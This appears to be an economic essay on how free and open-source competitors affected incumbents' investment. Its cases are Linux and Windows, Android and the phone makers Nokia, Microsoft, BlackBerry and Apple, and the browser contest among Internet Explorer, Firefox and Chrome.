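Economides and Katsamakas (2006), in *Linux vs. Windows*, compared investment in an operating system, which they call the platform, with investment in the applications that run on it. In the proprietary case, one company sells the platform at price p₀ and a separate developer sells an application at price p₁. The developer also pays the platform's owner a fee for each copy sold. Demand for the two products is

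platform: q₀ = a₀ − b₀p₀ − dp₁

application: q₁ = a₁ − b₁p₁ − dp₀

The numbers b₀ and b₁ measure how strongly a product's own price reduces its sales, and d measures how much each product's sales depend on the other being cheap. Companies invest to improve quality, represented by a₀ or a₁. In the open-source case, the platform is free and developers pay no fee. Some of its users are programmers who improve it, both for their own use and to gain a reputation.

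An application's developer always invests more in it on the free platform if development costs are the same on both. Users who pay nothing for the platform will pay more for the application, and its developer keeps all the revenue. The formulas imply that a small improvement to an application earns its developer between a quarter and four-ninths as much on the proprietary platform as on the free one.

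It is less clear whether the free platform itself would attract more investment. If reputation did not matter, more than half of its users would have to be programmers who worked on it. A strong desire for reputation can make up for a smaller proportion of such programmers.

The model leaves out hardware and cloud companies that fund a platform to help sell something else, as IBM did with Linux, so it probably understates investment in free platforms. The two platforms also never compete in the model. The study therefore compares two ways of organizing software development, and cannot show how Microsoft would change its investment when Linux arrived.

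### Did open-source competition speed up innovation?

In *The Impact of Entry and Competition by Open Source Software*, Bitzer and Schröder (2005) model two software producers that compete on the technological level of their products rather than on price. Each producer gains ρ from every copy in use, where ρ is money for a company and reputation for open-source programmers. The cost of developing and maintaining the software rises with its technological level at a rate c.

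The economists compare this competition with a monopolist that owns both products. The monopolist holds back because improving one of its products takes users from the other, a form of the replacement effect. Separate producers do not care about each other's losses, so each chooses a higher level of technology. The ratio of the competitive level to the monopoly level is

(α + 2β)/(α + β)

where β measures how easily users can substitute one product for the other and α is the underlying demand. With no substitution, competition has no effect. If α and β are equal, technology is 50 percent more advanced under competition, and each product earns 25 percent less. The increase can never exceed 100 percent.

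The model's result that innovation increases after a free rival enters assumes that the rival leaves ρ unchanged. A free product would normally force a company to lower its price and so earn less per copy. When α and β are equal, a fall of more than about 44 percent in the company's ρ would make it choose less advanced technology than the monopolist did, even if the open-source programmers' reward stayed the same.

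Bitzer and Schröder use release histories as evidence. They reason that a new version must contain a real improvement because it is costly to produce and install. The gaps between major versions of Windows shrank from five years before Windows 95 to one year before Windows XP in 2001. Two open-source desktop systems, GNOME and KDE, also released new versions more often once they were competing with each other. The economists describe their evidence as a first attempt and do not estimate how much of the change open-source competition caused.

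The Windows dates are particularly weak evidence. They cover desktop versions, but Linux competed mainly in servers and had only about 3 percent of the desktop market, according to a figure that Economides and Katsamakas cite. The dates also stop just before the trend reversed. In 2005 Microsoft was aiming to release the next version, Windows Vista, in the second half of 2006, about five years after XP, even though Linux was by then a much stronger competitor than in the 1990s.

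## Did rival phone makers spend more or less on their own systems after Android became free?

High switching costs helped Microsoft keep its server customers but protected it much less in phones, where a maker can choose a different operating system for each new model. Google announced Android, which uses the Linux kernel, in November 2007, and the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008. Most of the companies that had licensed Windows Mobile, Microsoft's phone system, soon moved to Android.

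Microsoft sold an operating system to phone makers, so Android competed directly with its product. Nokia, BlackBerry and Apple sold phones that ran their own systems. They did not need Android, but it let competitors with little software expertise make smartphones too.

### Google's offer to phone makers

Microsoft reportedly charged between $4 and $15 per phone for Windows Mobile, while Android had no licence fee. Nokia's average smartphone sold for €147 in 2010, so even the highest fee was less than a tenth of that price. *Structuring the Smartphone Industry* (Kenney and Pon, 2011) points out that the saving mattered most on cheaper phones, where profit margins were thin. Android also spared manufacturers the much larger cost of writing their own system. Without Android, weaker manufacturers could have paid Microsoft or adopted Symbian, which their competitor Nokia dominated.

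Anyone could use Android's published code, but Google attached conditions to its own apps and to the share of advertising revenue it offered phone makers and mobile networks. The table follows *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment on these terms.

| Agreement | What the phone maker received | What Google required |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | A licence for the Play Store, Google's app store | Pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser |
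| Anti-fragmentation | The licences needed to pre-install Google Search and the Play Store | Sell no devices with versions of Android that Google had not approved |
| Revenue share | Part of Google's advertising revenue | Pre-install no competing search service on an agreed range of devices |

A manufacturer that refused these terms could still sell Android phones, but without Google's app store. This made the free code much less useful outside China, where Google was largely absent.

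### Nokia kept up its research, then gave up its system

Nokia was the largest phone maker when Android appeared. In 1998 it had founded Symbian Ltd with Ericsson, Motorola and the British software company Psion to develop a common smartphone system. In June 2008 Nokia agreed to buy the rest of Symbian for about $410 million. When it completed the purchase that December, Nokia said the system would become royalty-free and eventually open source.

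Nokia was now competing with Android by offering another free system, Symbian. Nokia's *Interim report* (2011) recorded that the other members, including the other manufacturers, had withdrawn from the Symbian Foundation, the non-profit organization that managed the system, leaving Nokia in control of development. Kenney and Pon suggest that phone makers expect to be at a disadvantage on a system that a competitor controls. By contrast, IBM, HP and Intel could share the cost of Linux because none of them owned it.

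Nokia's total research spending hardly changed, from €5,968 million in 2008 to €5,909 million in 2009 and €5,863 million in 2010. Only about half was for phones. The rest was for NAVTEQ, a digital map company Nokia owned, and Nokia Siemens Networks, a jointly owned maker of mobile network equipment. The phone and map figures come from Nokia's *Form 20-F* (2011), its annual report to American regulators, and the networks figure is the group total minus those two.

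| Research spending | 2009 (€m) | 2010 (€m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and related services | 2,984 | 2,954 | −1% |
| Maps | 653 | 751 | +15% |
| Networks | 2,272 | 2,158 | −5% |
| Whole group | 5,909 | 5,863 | −1% |

In the last quarter of 2010, €89 million of the €201 million in research expense at Nokia's maps unit was amortization, the gradual writing down of assets Nokia had acquired, rather than new work. Nokia's total research expense rose 6 percent in 2008, but this is poor evidence of a response to Android because acquisitions affect the comparison with 2007. Nokia bought NAVTEQ in July 2008 and had included the whole networks company in its accounts only since April 2007.

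Even the figure for phones covers far more than operating systems. Nokia sold 353 million ordinary phones and 100 million smartphones in 2010, and it was developing two smartphone systems at once, Symbian and MeeGo. MeeGo was a Linux-based system it was building with Intel for its most advanced phones. Spending on smartphone software could have risen while spending on ordinary phones fell, without changing the total.

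Nokia could afford to continue. Its phone business made an operating profit of €3.3 billion in both 2009 and 2010, and the group ended 2010 with €12.3 billion in cash and other liquid assets. But its smartphones were losing market share. Nokia sold 48 percent more of them in 2010, while the smartphone market grew by an estimated 63 percent. The average price of Nokia's smartphones fell 21 percent, which the company attributed to competition and a larger proportion of cheaper models.

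On 11 February 2011 Nokia announced that Microsoft's new system, Windows Phone, would become its main smartphone platform. Kenney and Pon's paper, dated the previous day, had warned that Windows Phone was less open than Android and that choosing it would make Nokia's future depend on Microsoft. In April Nokia said it would cut 4,000 jobs and transfer about 3,000 Symbian employees to the consulting company Accenture.

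Nokia's spending on phone research then fell to about €2.4 billion in 2011 and €1.7 billion in 2012, more than 40 percent below its 2010 level. Some reduction was to be expected, because a company that licenses its operating system from another firm needs fewer software engineers. But Nokia's phone sales fell slightly faster, from €29.1 billion in 2010 to €15.7 billion in 2012. Research spending stayed close to 10 percent of sales throughout, and Nokia would probably have had to cut it even if it had kept Symbian.

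In September 2013 Nokia agreed to sell almost all of its phone business to Microsoft, and its shareholders approved the sale in November. Excluding the phone business, Nokia reported research spending of €2,619 million for 2013 and €3,081 million for 2012. Comparing either figure with the €5,863 million for 2010 would greatly exaggerate the cut, because Nokia was still doing phone research in 2012 and had only moved it elsewhere in its accounts.

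### Microsoft and HP bought phone makers

In response to the iPhone and Android, Microsoft abandoned Windows Mobile and designed a new system, Windows Phone, which went on sale in 2010. At first it charged manufacturers for the software. It also paid Nokia $250 million a quarter to support the new platform, although Nokia owed it licence fees in return. In April 2014 Microsoft stopped charging for Windows on devices with screens smaller than nine inches, including all phones. This was a much larger concession than it had made in response to Linux, when it cut the price of only a few restricted editions.

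Later that month Microsoft completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business, for about $9.4 billion including the cash it acquired. In July 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion, about four-fifths of the price, and announced up to 7,800 job cuts, mainly in phones. By October 2017 it had stopped developing new features for its phone system.

Microsoft's research spending rose from $8.7 billion in fiscal 2010 to $12.0 billion in fiscal 2015, but stayed at about 13 or 14 percent of revenue. Microsoft published no separate figure for Windows Phone, so its actions are better evidence. It paid for a new system and subsidized its main customer, then bought that customer when other manufacturers chose Android. The purchase and the write-off don't count as research, but both were part of the cost of trying to stay in the market.

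HP made a similar attempt on a smaller scale. In April 2010 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion for Palm, an early maker of handheld computers, to get its patents and its new phone system, webOS. Critics had liked the software, but Palm's phone was weak and few people bought it. HP could fund further development with money from its other businesses, but in August 2011, little more than a year after buying Palm, it announced that it would stop making webOS phones and tablets.

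### BlackBerry and Apple

BlackBerry, known until 2013 as Research In Motion, made phones with physical keyboards and secure email that were popular with businesses. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. The figures below come from the two companies' annual reports. BlackBerry's fiscal year ends around the start of March and Apple's ends in September. Apple's sales for 2008 and 2009 are the figures it restated after accounting rules for iPhones changed.

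| Fiscal year | BlackBerry revenue ($bn) | BlackBerry research ($bn) | Share of revenue | Apple sales ($bn) | Apple research ($bn) | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 6.0 | 0.36 | 6.0% | 37.5 | 1.11 | 3.0% |
| 2009 | 11.1 | 0.68 | 6.2% | 42.9 | 1.33 | 3.1% |
| 2011 | 19.9 | 1.35 | 6.8% | 108.2 | 2.43 | 2.2% |
| 2013 | 11.1 | 1.51 | 13.6% | 170.9 | 4.48 | 2.6% |
| 2015 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 21.3% | 233.7 | 8.07 | 3.5% |
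| 2017 | 1.3 | 0.31 | 23.4% | 229.2 | 11.58 | 5.1% |

BlackBerry's research spending quadrupled between 2008 and 2013. Its revenue was also growing for most of that time, so the increase does not show that competition made it invest. The last two years are more informative, because revenue fell 44 percent between fiscal 2011 and 2013 while research spending rose 12 percent. This fits the escape-competition effect, as BlackBerry was using software from QNX, a company it had bought in 2010, to develop a replacement for its old system.

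The new system, BlackBerry 10, did not arrive until January 2013, more than five years after the iPhone. It sold badly, and research spending fell by more than half over the next two fiscal years. In 2015 BlackBerry released a phone that ran Android, and in September 2016 it announced that it would stop designing its own phones. It continued to sell security software and QNX's systems for cars, so some of the research spending in the later rows of the table had nothing to do with phones.

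The share of revenue spent on research rose sharply at both BlackBerry and Sun when their revenue fell. But Sun kept up most of its research for eight years after its sales peaked, while BlackBerry's research spending fell to less than half its highest level within four years. BlackBerry may have had less time because phone buyers replace their devices every few years, while businesses can keep their servers and support contracts for much longer.

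Apple increased its research spending every year, reaching $31.4 billion in fiscal 2024 and $34.6 billion in 2025, or 8.0 and 8.3 percent of sales, compared with 3.0 percent in 2008. But the timing does not fit a simple response to Android. Research fell as a share of sales between 2009 and 2011, when Android was spreading fastest, because iPhone sales grew faster than the research budget. Most of the increase came later, as Apple also designed its own computer chips, watches, headsets and AI software.

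Apple is also a poor example of a company whose product had been commoditized. Its customers could not buy its operating system separately or install Android on an iPhone, and many were willing to pay more for the combination of software and hardware. In terms of the worked example, Apple could expect a large profit from its next phone because free software would not let a competitor copy the whole product. Its spending shows that a profitable firm can keep investing while competing with a free rival. Nokia and BlackBerry, whose profits collapsed, are better examples of commoditization.

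### How much of this did Android cause?

The iPhone changed the market before Android had many users. Kenney and Pon give the following shares of worldwide smartphone sales.

| System | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 63.5% | 52.4% | 47.2% |
| BlackBerry | 9.6% | 16.6% | 20.8% |
| iPhone | 2.7% | 8.2% | 15.1% |
| Windows Mobile | 12.2% | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Android | – | 0.5% | 4.7% |

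Symbian's share fell by 16 percentage points in two years, but the market grew, so its unit sales stayed at about 78 million. BlackBerry and the iPhone took most of that growth. Android phones made up about 8 million of the 166 million smartphones sold in 2009, too few to explain Symbian's lost share. But by the end of 2010, Android had about 26 percent of the market and the iPhone 17 percent, while Symbian had fallen to 37 percent. The 2010 figures come from another research firm, so the comparison with 2009 is approximate, but Android was clearly growing much faster than the iPhone by then.

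Even this growth was partly due to Apple. At first, AT&T was the only US mobile network that could sell the iPhone, and it took customers from the other networks, which needed a comparable phone quickly. According to Kenney and Pon, Android was the only practical choice for many of them, because Windows Mobile was inferior and seemed to cost more. Android would probably have spread more slowly without the iPhone. If Android had not existed, the networks and manufacturers would have had to wait for Windows Phone or another system, and Nokia might have had longer to finish MeeGo.

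Android and Symbian were both free to manufacturers, so price alone cannot explain why Android beat Symbian. Nokia's bigger problem was attracting app developers. By early 2011 the iPhone had about 250,000 apps and Android had more than 100,000. Downloads from Nokia's own store were also growing, from 2.7 million a day in October 2010 to more than 4 million by January. But developers who had written for Symbian would have had to invest again in MeeGo, and then in Windows Phone.

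This contest for developers weakened the incentive to improve a losing system. BlackBerry and Microsoft could pay for better software, but they could not sell many phones without apps or attract enough apps without selling phones. Their later cuts may therefore reflect a market that could support only a few systems as much as they reflect Android being free. A paid system with Google's services and a similar number of apps might also have driven them out, although it would have attracted manufacturers more slowly.

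The recession also complicates the comparison. Nokia said that a sharp fall in consumer spending reduced its phone sales in late 2008, when only one Android phone had been released. Nokia employed 39,350 people in research at the end of 2008 and 35,869 at the end of 2010, but it attributed its 2010 savings in phone research to general cost-cutting in response to market conditions. As with Sun, there is no unaffected company to compare with Nokia.

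### Where the profit went

Kenney and Pon argue that Google's advertising business made its challenge to Nokia different from Apple's. Nokia could in principle answer the iPhone with a better phone or a lower price. But lower phone prices helped Google, because more people would then use its search engine, and Nokia had no comparable advertising business with which to respond. Google also wanted to stop Apple or Microsoft from controlling access to search on phones, because either could have replaced Google as the default. Google pays browser makers to keep its search engine the default for the same reason.

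Kenney and Pon argued that a free system moved value from the operating system to online services. Pon, Seppälä and Kenney developed this argument in *One Ring to Unite Them All* (2015). They concluded that the "bottleneck", the part of the system from which a company can control the rest, was moving from the device to internet services. Pon cited Amazon and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as further evidence in *Smartphones, Apps, and Digital Flows* (2015). Both had built their own products and services on Android's free code, so the operating system no longer distinguished one company from another.

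These studies compare the companies' strategies and do not measure how much profit each layer earned. Pon's figures for app stores suggest that services were still a small business for Apple at the time. Apple paid app developers $10 billion in 2014. At its usual commission of 30 percent, it would have kept a little over $4 billion, or about 2 percent of that year's sales. Apple earned most of its money from hardware, which people bought partly for its exclusive operating system. Only Apple could keep its system off other companies' phones, so it could charge for the system through the price of its own.

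Manufacturers that adopted Android did not generally become rich. Evans (2014), in *Android instability*, judged that every Android brand except Samsung was too small and failing. These manufacturers had saved the cost of developing a system, but so had their competitors, and customers could compare phones that ran nearly the same software. Google had more reason to worry about how many phones they sold than about their margins.

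Google's total research spending rose from $2.8 billion in 2008 to $5.2 billion in 2011, when its search and advertising businesses were also expanding. It did not publish a figure for Android, so it is impossible to say whether its spending on Android made up for what Nokia, Microsoft and BlackBerry eventually cut. By 2017 there were fewer independent efforts to develop a phone system, and the two dominant systems belonged to companies with very large profits from hardware or other products.

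### How Google kept control of a free system

Google's control of Android depends on the parts that are not free. *How Google plays hardball with Android*, a blog post about an investigation by the journalist Ron Amadeo, describes how Google replaced many of Android's open-source apps with closed ones. Manufacturers that wanted the closed apps could not also make devices with unapproved versions of Android. Amazon built its own version for its Kindle Fire tablets without Google's apps, but Evans saw little effect on the wider market. Most Android phones in China also lacked Google's services, so manufacturers there had more freedom to develop alternatives.

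In May 2019, American trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei introduced its own system, HarmonyOS, that August, and in October 2024 launched a version that no longer ran Android apps. Huawei's large home market, where few people used Google's apps anyway, made this investment more practical than it would have been for a European or American company.

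In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, concluding that the company had used its Android agreements to protect its dominant position in search. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026.

The judges accepted that users tend to keep preinstalled apps, and that the anti-fragmentation agreements could limit the market for incompatible versions of Android. They also ruled that the Commission did not need to show what would have happened without the agreements. The case supports the view that Google's contracts discouraged manufacturers from building their own versions, but it provides no estimate of how much more they would otherwise have invested.

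The Commission's decision also led Google to start charging manufacturers for its apps on phones sold in Europe in October 2018. The fee was reportedly up to $40 per device, though Google offered payments that could cancel it for manufacturers that installed Search and Chrome. The highest fee was well above what Microsoft had reportedly asked for Windows Mobile. Android's basic code was still free, but Google could charge for its apps because customers expected the Play Store and its other apps on their phones.

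Android's development has since become less open. Kenney and Pon had already noted in 2011 that outsiders could not follow or contribute to much of the work on its core. In March 2025 Google moved all of that work to private versions of the code, but promised to keep publishing the source after each release. In 2026 it began publishing the source only twice a year. Companies that build independent versions now have to wait longer for changes, while manufacturers with a Google licence can see the private code earlier.

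Google has also introduced new rules for installing apps, which took effect on 30 September for Android users in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. People there can now install an app in the usual way only if its developer, wherever based, has verified their identity. Developers who distribute their apps outside Google's store must provide identification and pay $25, according to press coverage quoted in *Android Sideloading Waiting Period*. The requirement will expand worldwide from January 2027, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

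Users can still install apps from unverified developers, but the new process includes a restart and a 24-hour wait (Android Authority, *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow*, 2026). In *Android developer verification* (2026), Google's Forsythe said this lets experienced users take an informed risk while protecting others. The rules apply only to Google-certified devices, so a manufacturer can avoid them by giving up certification, but it then loses the Play Store.

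## Why did Microsoft stop improving Internet Explorer, and what made it start again?

Microsoft charged for its server and phone operating systems while rivals gave theirs away, but it gave away its web browser. Netscape charged for its Navigator browser in the mid-1990s and had about 80 percent of the market at its peak in 1996. Microsoft considered charging for Internet Explorer but decided to include it in Windows at no extra cost, and Netscape eventually had to stop charging too.

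Microsoft wanted to protect Windows. If programmers wrote applications that ran inside Navigator, people could use them on any computer and would have less need for Windows. From 1995 Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing its own browser. The browser team grew from five or six developers in early 1995 to more than 1,000 in 1999.

The browser contest offers direct evidence of racing, which the Unix and phone cases mostly lack. In *Internet Explorer Has Officially Retired*, Slivka (2021) recalls starting the project in October 1994 with a team of six. The team shipped three versions in 22 months, and Slivka and many colleagues worked 80 to 100 hours a week for 17 of those months. By August 1999 Internet Explorer had 76 percent of the market, according to a figure cited in *The rise of Chrome* (Tamary and Feitelson, 2015).

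Internet Explorer was already free, so later rivals could win users only by offering a better browser. Microsoft's response therefore shows how a dominant company reacts to competition on quality rather than price.

### Seven versions, then a five-year gap

The dates up to 2001 come from Coding Horror's *Did IE6 Make Web 2.0 Possible?*, by the programmer Jeff Atwood.

| Version | Released | Months since the previous version |
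|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | August 1995 | – |
| 2.0 | November 1995 | 3 |
| 3.0 | August 1996 | 9 |
| 4.0 | September 1997 | 13 |
| 5.0 | March 1999 | 18 |
| 5.5 | July 2000 | 16 |
| 6.0 | August 2001 | 13 |
| 7.0 | October 2006 | 62 |

In *What have you guys been doing since IE6?*, a blog post written while version 7 was in development, Dean Hachamovitch, the general manager of the Internet Explorer team, described what its members did after version 6. Many of the people who had built the browser's underlying technology moved to new tools for writing Windows applications, including a graphics system code-named Avalon. Many who had designed its appearance and controls went to the Windows desktop, MSN or instant messaging. Others fixed security flaws or made special changes for corporate customers, and some left for unrelated products such as Office and Xbox. Microsoft had therefore moved its browser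 developers to other work and was still paying them.

An unnamed Microsoft executive told the writer Charles Ferguson in 2004 that the company had "effectively disbanded the Internet Explorer group after killing Netscape" (quoted in Willison, 2004). Other accounts disagree about when this happened. In *Dean Hachamovitch*, an interview with the team's manager, Lindberg dates it to shortly after the release of version 6, while Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates it to May 2003 in its timeline. Willison (2004) noted in *You mean there IS an IE team?* that some kind of team still existed in January 2004, though it had released only security patches for more than two years. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that the people developing new features left and a maintenance group stayed.

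Beating Netscape had weakened Microsoft's incentive to improve Internet Explorer. The browser's share peaked at about 95 percent, so Microsoft had few users left to win. A better version would mostly have replaced older copies of the same free product. This resembles the replacement effect, except that the new version would have replaced old software rather than existing profits.

### Was the delay an accident?

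Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said the company had tied its browser work to the version of Windows after XP (Schwartz, 2008, *Ballmer Acknowledges Mistakes, Offers Insights on Roadmap at MIX08*). That version, code-named Longhorn and later sold as Vista, took more than five years. Ballmer called the wait for a new browser "painfully long" and said Microsoft should have developed new features separately before integrating them into Windows.

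This explains why the gap became so long, but Microsoft had chosen to make the browser wait for Windows when the browser had no strong rival. In early 1997, when Netscape was still a threat, Microsoft had instead decided to delay Windows 98 until Internet Explorer 4 was ready, even though Windows was its most important product and computer makers wanted the new version in time for the Christmas season.

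Hachamovitch told Lindberg that security had come first. Customers asked for a safer browser in 2003, so Microsoft concentrated on Service Pack 2, a large update to Windows XP, before turning to Internet Explorer 7. The repairs took a lot of work because Microsoft had to fix several versions of the browser in many languages without breaking the websites and programs that relied on them. This explanation fits the second half of the gap better than the first, since Hachamovitch also said that security had seemed far less urgent in 2001. The repairs were also mostly upkeep rather than frontier investment, and Hachamovitch wrote "No, it's not enough" in his own post when addressing whether Microsoft had done enough.

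A less charitable explanation is that Microsoft held the browser back on purpose. The software writer Joel Spolsky argued on his blog, Joel on Software, that Microsoft feared web applications would eliminate the need for Windows. Microsoft did fear this in the 1990s, and it responded by spending more on its own browser while Netscape was strong, but after Netscape lost, the same fear gave it a reason to spend less.

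Slivka's account partly supports Spolsky. Slivka writes that Ballmer wanted to defend Windows and Office from the internet, and that the browser team was told to focus on Windows. Microsoft released its last Macintosh version of the browser in 2003. But Slivka and the other main supporters of a broader internet strategy had left by 2000, so his account of the gap is not first-hand. He also describes a decision to favour Windows, not an order to obstruct the web.

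Atwood rejects the idea that Microsoft deliberately sabotaged web applications. He argues that to hinder them, it should have released a slightly incompatible browser every year. Instead, programmers had one stable browser to write for, and they made heavy use of XMLHttpRequest, a feature Microsoft had introduced in 1999 that lets a page fetch new data without reloading. This is a good argument about how the gap between releases affected web applications, but it is weaker on motive because Microsoft could have misjudged the effect.

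The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. Without a strong rival, Microsoft could safely move its developers to Windows projects that it expected to be more valuable, and Longhorn's delays then kept a new browser from reaching the public. Protecting Windows may have made that choice more attractive, but Microsoft could have neglected its browser without any plan to hold back the web.

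### Firefox and the return of the browser team

Firefox grew out of Netscape's defeat. Netscape published its browser's source code in 1998 so that outside programmers could help develop it. In 2001 three developers who thought the resulting software had become bloated began a simpler version. In July 2003 Netscape's owner, AOL, gave $2 million to help set up the Mozilla Foundation, which took over the work.

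The gap in Internet Explorer's development helped Mozilla's new browser, Firefox, attract users. A member of the Mozilla project said in eWeek's *The New Browser War* that Firefox gained users because Internet Explorer was in terrible shape. In June 2004, a serious security flaw in Internet Explorer led the US government's computer-security team to recommend alternatives. Daily downloads of Firefox test versions then rose from 20,000 to more than 250,000, according to Mozilla. The first full version came out on 9 November. By October 2005, people had downloaded Firefox more than 100 million times (Mozilla, 2005).

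Microsoft reacted before it had lost many users. The measurement firm WebSideStory put Internet Explorer's share at 95.5 percent in June 2004 and 92.9 percent in October, according to LinuxInsider. By December, the executive Ferguson interviewed had said that Microsoft had recently rebuilt its browser group because Firefox's share was growing and a better browser would be useful in the search market. Microsoft was therefore responding to a rival and also trying to strengthen its position in search, a profitable complement to the browser.

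The public plan changed more slowly. Around the end of 2004, Microsoft still intended to wait for Longhorn, according to an article summarized in didde's *Microsoft Not Worried about FireFox*. In February 2005 the company announced that it would also release Internet Explorer 7 for Windows XP. The announcement, Hachamovitch's *IE7*, attributed the decision to customers who wanted better security sooner, and it did not mention Firefox. Customer demand and competition from Firefox are compatible explanations, since customers' complaints mattered more once they had a good alternative.

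Firefox seems to have brought Microsoft's next browser forward by only a few months. Microsoft had already planned a new browser for Longhorn, which went on general sale as Vista in early 2007. Internet Explorer 7 came out in October 2006, six days before Firefox 2. The larger change was that people could install it on Windows XP without waiting to buy a new system. Firefox may also have influenced the browser's design. Lindberg thought that many of Internet Explorer 7's features seemed inspired by Firefox, and Hachamovitch said he had tried competing browsers while developing it.

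At a Microsoft conference in March 2006, Gates admitted that "we waited too long for a browser release" and said that work on the next two versions had begun (Gates 2006, *Microsoft MIX06 Conference*). He promised new versions as often as every nine to twelve months, according to InformationWeek's *Gates Vows A New Internet Explorer Every Year*. Earlier that year, however, Webster's *Microsoft Employees Ponder the Fate of Internet Explorer* (2006) had reported complaints from several employees that senior managers were still neglecting the browser.

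Ballmer said in March 2008 that Microsoft was "investing as heavily as we ever had in the browser", but Schwartz quotes no figure from him to compare with the 1990s budget. The release dates suggest a real but limited recovery. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 11 for Windows 7 in early November 2013, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft IE Chief Takes New Role* (2013). That makes four new versions in the seven years after Internet Explorer 7, or one every 21 months on average, compared with one every 12 months between 1995 and 2001.

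### Chrome and the contest over speed

Google released its Chrome browser in September 2008 and published most of the code as the open-source project Chromium. Websites were becoming more like applications, so people had begun to notice how quickly a browser ran JavaScript, the programming language that makes web pages interactive. A Google product manager said in Swartz (2010), *Race is on in browser wars as users' habits shift*, that "browser performance started to matter again."

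The following market shares come from LinuxInsider, InternetNews' *Happy Birthday, Firefox 1.0*, Linux Magazine's *Little Browser Grows Up*, Swartz, and Tamary and Feitelson. A dash means the browser did not yet exist or the source gives no figure.

| Date | Measured by | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | WebSideStory | 95.5% | – | – |
| October 2004 | WebSideStory | 92.9% | – | – |
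| November 2005 | OneStat | 85% | 11.5% | – |
| November 2009 | Net Applications | 65% | 24% | under 5% |
| October 2010 | Net Applications | 59% | 23% | 8.5% |
| January 2015 | Net Applications | 58% | – | 23% |
| January 2015 | StatCounter | 21.1% | 18.7% | 51.7% |

The two measurements for January 2015 differ so much partly because StatCounter counted page loads, while Net Applications tried to count each user once a day. People who visit many pages therefore count for much more in StatCounter's figures. Net Applications also used a smaller sample of websites and adjusted for the amount of internet traffic in each country. Tamary and Feitelson trust StatCounter more, but Swartz reported in 2010 that analysts generally preferred Net Applications.

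How successful Microsoft's return appears depends on the data source. Net Applications recorded almost no loss of share for Internet Explorer between 2010 and 2015, while StatCounter recorded a fall from just under half of page loads in September 2010 to about a fifth.

### Was Chrome a better browser?

Tamary and Feitelson tested whether Chrome's quality could explain its rise. They installed every version of the three main browsers released between mid-2008 and the end of 2013 (Chrome 1 to 31, Firefox 3 to 26 and Internet Explorer 8 to 11). They ran the older versions on a computer with 32-bit Windows 7 and the newer ones on an identical computer with 64-bit Windows 7. To check that this did not distort the comparison, they tried a third of the versions on both machines and found no dramatic differences.

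| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SunSpider | JavaScript speed | Chrome led until 2010, then Internet Explorer |
| PeaceKeeper | Mainly JavaScript speed | Chrome led throughout |
| BrowserMark | General performance | Chrome led and Internet Explorer came last |
| CanvasMark | Drawing graphics | Chrome usually led, but its scores varied widely |
| Start-up time | First launch after starting the computer | Chrome led at first, Firefox by 2013 |
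| HTML5 | Support for the language that describes web pages | Chrome led from version 4 |
| CSS3 | Support for the language that styles them | Chrome led |
| Browserscope | Security features | Chrome led in nearly every version |

Microsoft caught up with Chrome on the SunSpider test. Internet Explorer 8 came out after the first version of Chrome but took five times as long to complete the test. Version 9, released in 2011, was faster than Chrome. One of its improvements skipped code whose results were never used, and some critics accused Microsoft of designing it to raise the SunSpider score. Internet Explorer remained well behind on PeaceKeeper, so some of its gain may have been specific to SunSpider. Competition had pushed Microsoft to improve its browser, but Microsoft may also have put some effort into raising a published score.

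Chrome's progress was uneven too. Its CanvasMark score halved in version 18, and version 29 took two and a half times as long to start as version 28. Google was releasing a new version every few weeks by then. Working so fast could have caused these setbacks, but the study did not test whether slower releases would have prevented them.

Tamary and Feitelson compared Chrome, Firefox and Internet Explorer on 25 features. They had started with 43 and removed those that all three browsers already had when Chrome arrived or added at about the same time. A browser got a "win" if it introduced a feature more than one release cycle before both rivals, and a "loss" if it was similarly late or never added the feature. Chrome had six wins and five losses, and Firefox had five wins and six losses. Internet Explorer had no wins and 13 losses, even though counting in release cycles favours a browser with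 infrequent releases, and Chrome could go through eight versions in the time Microsoft took to produce one.

In a survey of 254 people, about 40 percent of the ratings for features that Chrome introduced first were in the top two of five levels of importance, compared with 29 percent for features that Firefox introduced first. The figure was 49 percent for features that Chrome added late, so Google had not simply added the most important ones first. The respondents came from Reddit and from computer science groups at two Israeli universities, and probably cared about different features from the average user.

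Tamary and Feitelson concluded that Chrome's rise was consistent with technical superiority, but that Google's brand and advertising probably also contributed. In their tests, Internet Explorer was still improving years after Microsoft rebuilt its team, but it remained behind on most of them. The tests do not include Internet Explorer 6 or 7, so they cannot show how far Microsoft fell behind during the gap or how much it recovered with its first new version.

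### What made these rivals credible

This history is good evidence that a dominant company can neglect a product when it has no serious competitor and invest in it again when one appears. It is less useful for predicting what happens when a free competitor destroys a company's profits. Internet Explorer had no sales revenue to lose, and Microsoft could fund its development with money from Windows and Office. Nokia and BlackBerry had to fund new phone operating systems while their main businesses were shrinking.

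Microsoft's rivals were also unusually well funded for makers of free software. Mozilla funded Firefox mainly with payments from search companies, and Google could support Chrome with its advertising profits. A free browser without such income might have improved too slowly to worry Microsoft.

Antitrust law also helped Microsoft's rivals. The American government sued Microsoft in 1998 over its treatment of Netscape, and a court approved the settlement in 2002. Microsoft had to let computer makers and users hide Internet Explorer and install other browsers, according to PVS-Studio, a software company's blog. In the 1990s it had offered computer makers and internet providers money or other benefits to favour its browser over Netscape's Navigator. With less freedom to block rivals this way, Microsoft had more reason to compete on quality. Firefox might have had less effect on Microsoft's investment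 in its browser if Microsoft could still have kept rivals off new computers.

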